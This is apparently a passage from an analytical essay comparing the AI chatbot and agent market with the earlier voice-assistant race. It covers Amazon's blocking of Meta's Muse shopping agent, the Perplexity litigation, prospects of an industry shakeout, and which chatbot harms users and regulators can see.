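On 20 September 2026 Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI agent, from its online shop. People who had sent the agent to buy something saw a message saying that an unauthorised AI agent was breaking Amazon's terms. Amazon had asked Meta to exclude the shop from Muse, and Meta had declined, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*.

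Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing, seemed to capture customers' login details, and bypassed the personal recommendations on Amazon's pages. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could not see people's passwords or payment methods and that it kept whatever users shared in secure storage.

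Some of these objections may be sound, just as Google may have had good reasons to object to two assistants on one Sonos speaker. But in both disputes, the company that objected also stood to lose customers. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon's fight with Meta*, describes the quarrel over Muse as one about who owns the relationship with the customer. An agent that does the buying also has no use for the adverts on Amazon's pages. Evans says that shops in general do not want to become somebody else's supplier of data, and notes that all of the delivery company Instacart's profit comes from adverts.

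Amazon has changed sides since the dispute over concurrency. Bezos favoured open access in 2020, when it would have helped Amazon on phones, but in 2026 Amazon owns the shop that other companies' agents want to use. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. Constantin's *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* (2026) reports that Andy Jassy told analysts he expected to work with outside agents eventually, but that few people shopped that way yet and Amazon's own assistant would be the main one.

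Jassy was referring to Alexa for Shopping, which had more than 400 million users in a year. He said that Americans who use it spend 50 per cent more per order than those who don't. As with downstream impact, the assistant may not have caused the extra spending, because people planning a large order have more reason to ask for help. Meta reports that shopping is already Muse's most common use, so the two companies disagree about how large this business is today.

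The outcome may differ from Sonos's. Sonos needed Google's permission, but a shopping agent can open a website much as a customer does, and the courts have so far been unwilling to stop it. In August 2026 a federal appeals court lifted an order that had kept the AI company Perplexity's agent out of Amazon's shop, saying the ban would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). The court left that ruling in place in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon has since filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, so the case continues. The voice race is a very good guide to the companies' motives here, but a much weaker guide to who will win.

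### Will there be another shakeout?

Several writers have compared chatbots directly with voice assistants. *Why Voice Failed as a Platform*, published on Talking to Computers by the author of a book on building voice assistant skills, blames the failure on the difficulty of finding out what an assistant could do and rejects privacy as a cause. Soon after ChatGPT's release, the same writer predicted that chat would also fail as a platform for outside businesses. Dodds similarly argues in *AI beyond the chat interface* that most people facing an empty box will ask for something simple and familiar.

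In *Unbundling AI*, Evans (2023) thinks the comparison is half right. He attributes Alexa's failure to its fixed list of commands, a limit that language models largely remove, and to the possibility that asking and answering is a poor way to do most work, however good the answers are. A spreadsheet lets its user see and change unfinished work, whereas a chatbot in 2023 mostly returned a new answer each time. In *The AI summer* (2024), he suggests that ChatGPT's quick success might be a trap, because a chatbot looks like a finished product before anyone has worked out what it is for.

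The prediction about platforms looks wrong for businesses, which now pay billions to build on language models, but it could still prove right for consumers. Agents such as Muse and Dots also weaken the argument about empty boxes, because they can carry out a whole task and sometimes start one unprompted. However, Jassy says that shopping through them is not yet more convenient than going to the shop.

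Others expect a shakeout for reasons that have little to do with Alexa. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, has agreed that AI is in a bubble and that "a lot of people will lose a lot of money" (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI board chair doubles down on CEO Sam Altman's belief*). Evans counts about half a dozen organisations with models of roughly equal ability, and sees nothing that would give any of them a permanent lead. He thinks the industry could develop like airliners and advanced chips, where each generation cost more to develop until only a few manufacturers could afford it.

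An AI shakeout caused by the cost of new models would differ from the one in smart speakers. Microsoft and Facebook left a market in which even the winners made no money, whereas companies that drop out of the AI race may leave behind a valuable one. An AI shakeout would also be harder to predict, since revenue could keep rising until the next generation of models cost more than some companies could raise.

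The voice race is a clearer warning for today's AI leaders, who could lose their advantage if the technology changes. Siegler (2024) argues in *Being Too Early Is Worse Than Being Late* that Amazon dominated the market for assistants until the technology changed.

### Which harms people can see

Human review of voice recordings stayed hidden until reviewers leaked it, but many chatbot harms are visible to the user. A false answer appears on the screen, and a conversation that ends badly leaves a written record that a family can read and a lawyer can use in court. When an agent shops or sends email, the people and companies it deals with can also notice problems, as Amazon did with Muse.

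Regulators have also reacted faster. When Character.AI's user chats went up for sale in its bankruptcy, 42 state attorneys general objected, TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026). The company later said the buyer would get user data along with the service, but not the accounts or data of people under 18. No state officials intervened like this before the 2019 disclosures, because they knew no more than the public did.

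Other practices remain as hidden as human review of voice recordings was. Users cannot see who reads their chats, what a company trains on, or what it found when it tested a model before release. Competition could affect these practices without outsiders noticing.

Better visibility may not be enough to stop a harmful product that makes money. Companies retreated from voice assistants because of losses, and a profitable company wouldn't have that reason to retreat. The three settlements over voice recordings came to $188 million, roughly what Anthropic took in on an average day in the third quarter of 2026. A fine of that size would hardly influence a decision about a successful product, so any restraint would have to come from much larger penalties, rules, or customers leaving. Even a company's collapse may not remove the product. Character.AI is bankrupt but says its chatbots will keep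 running under the new owner.
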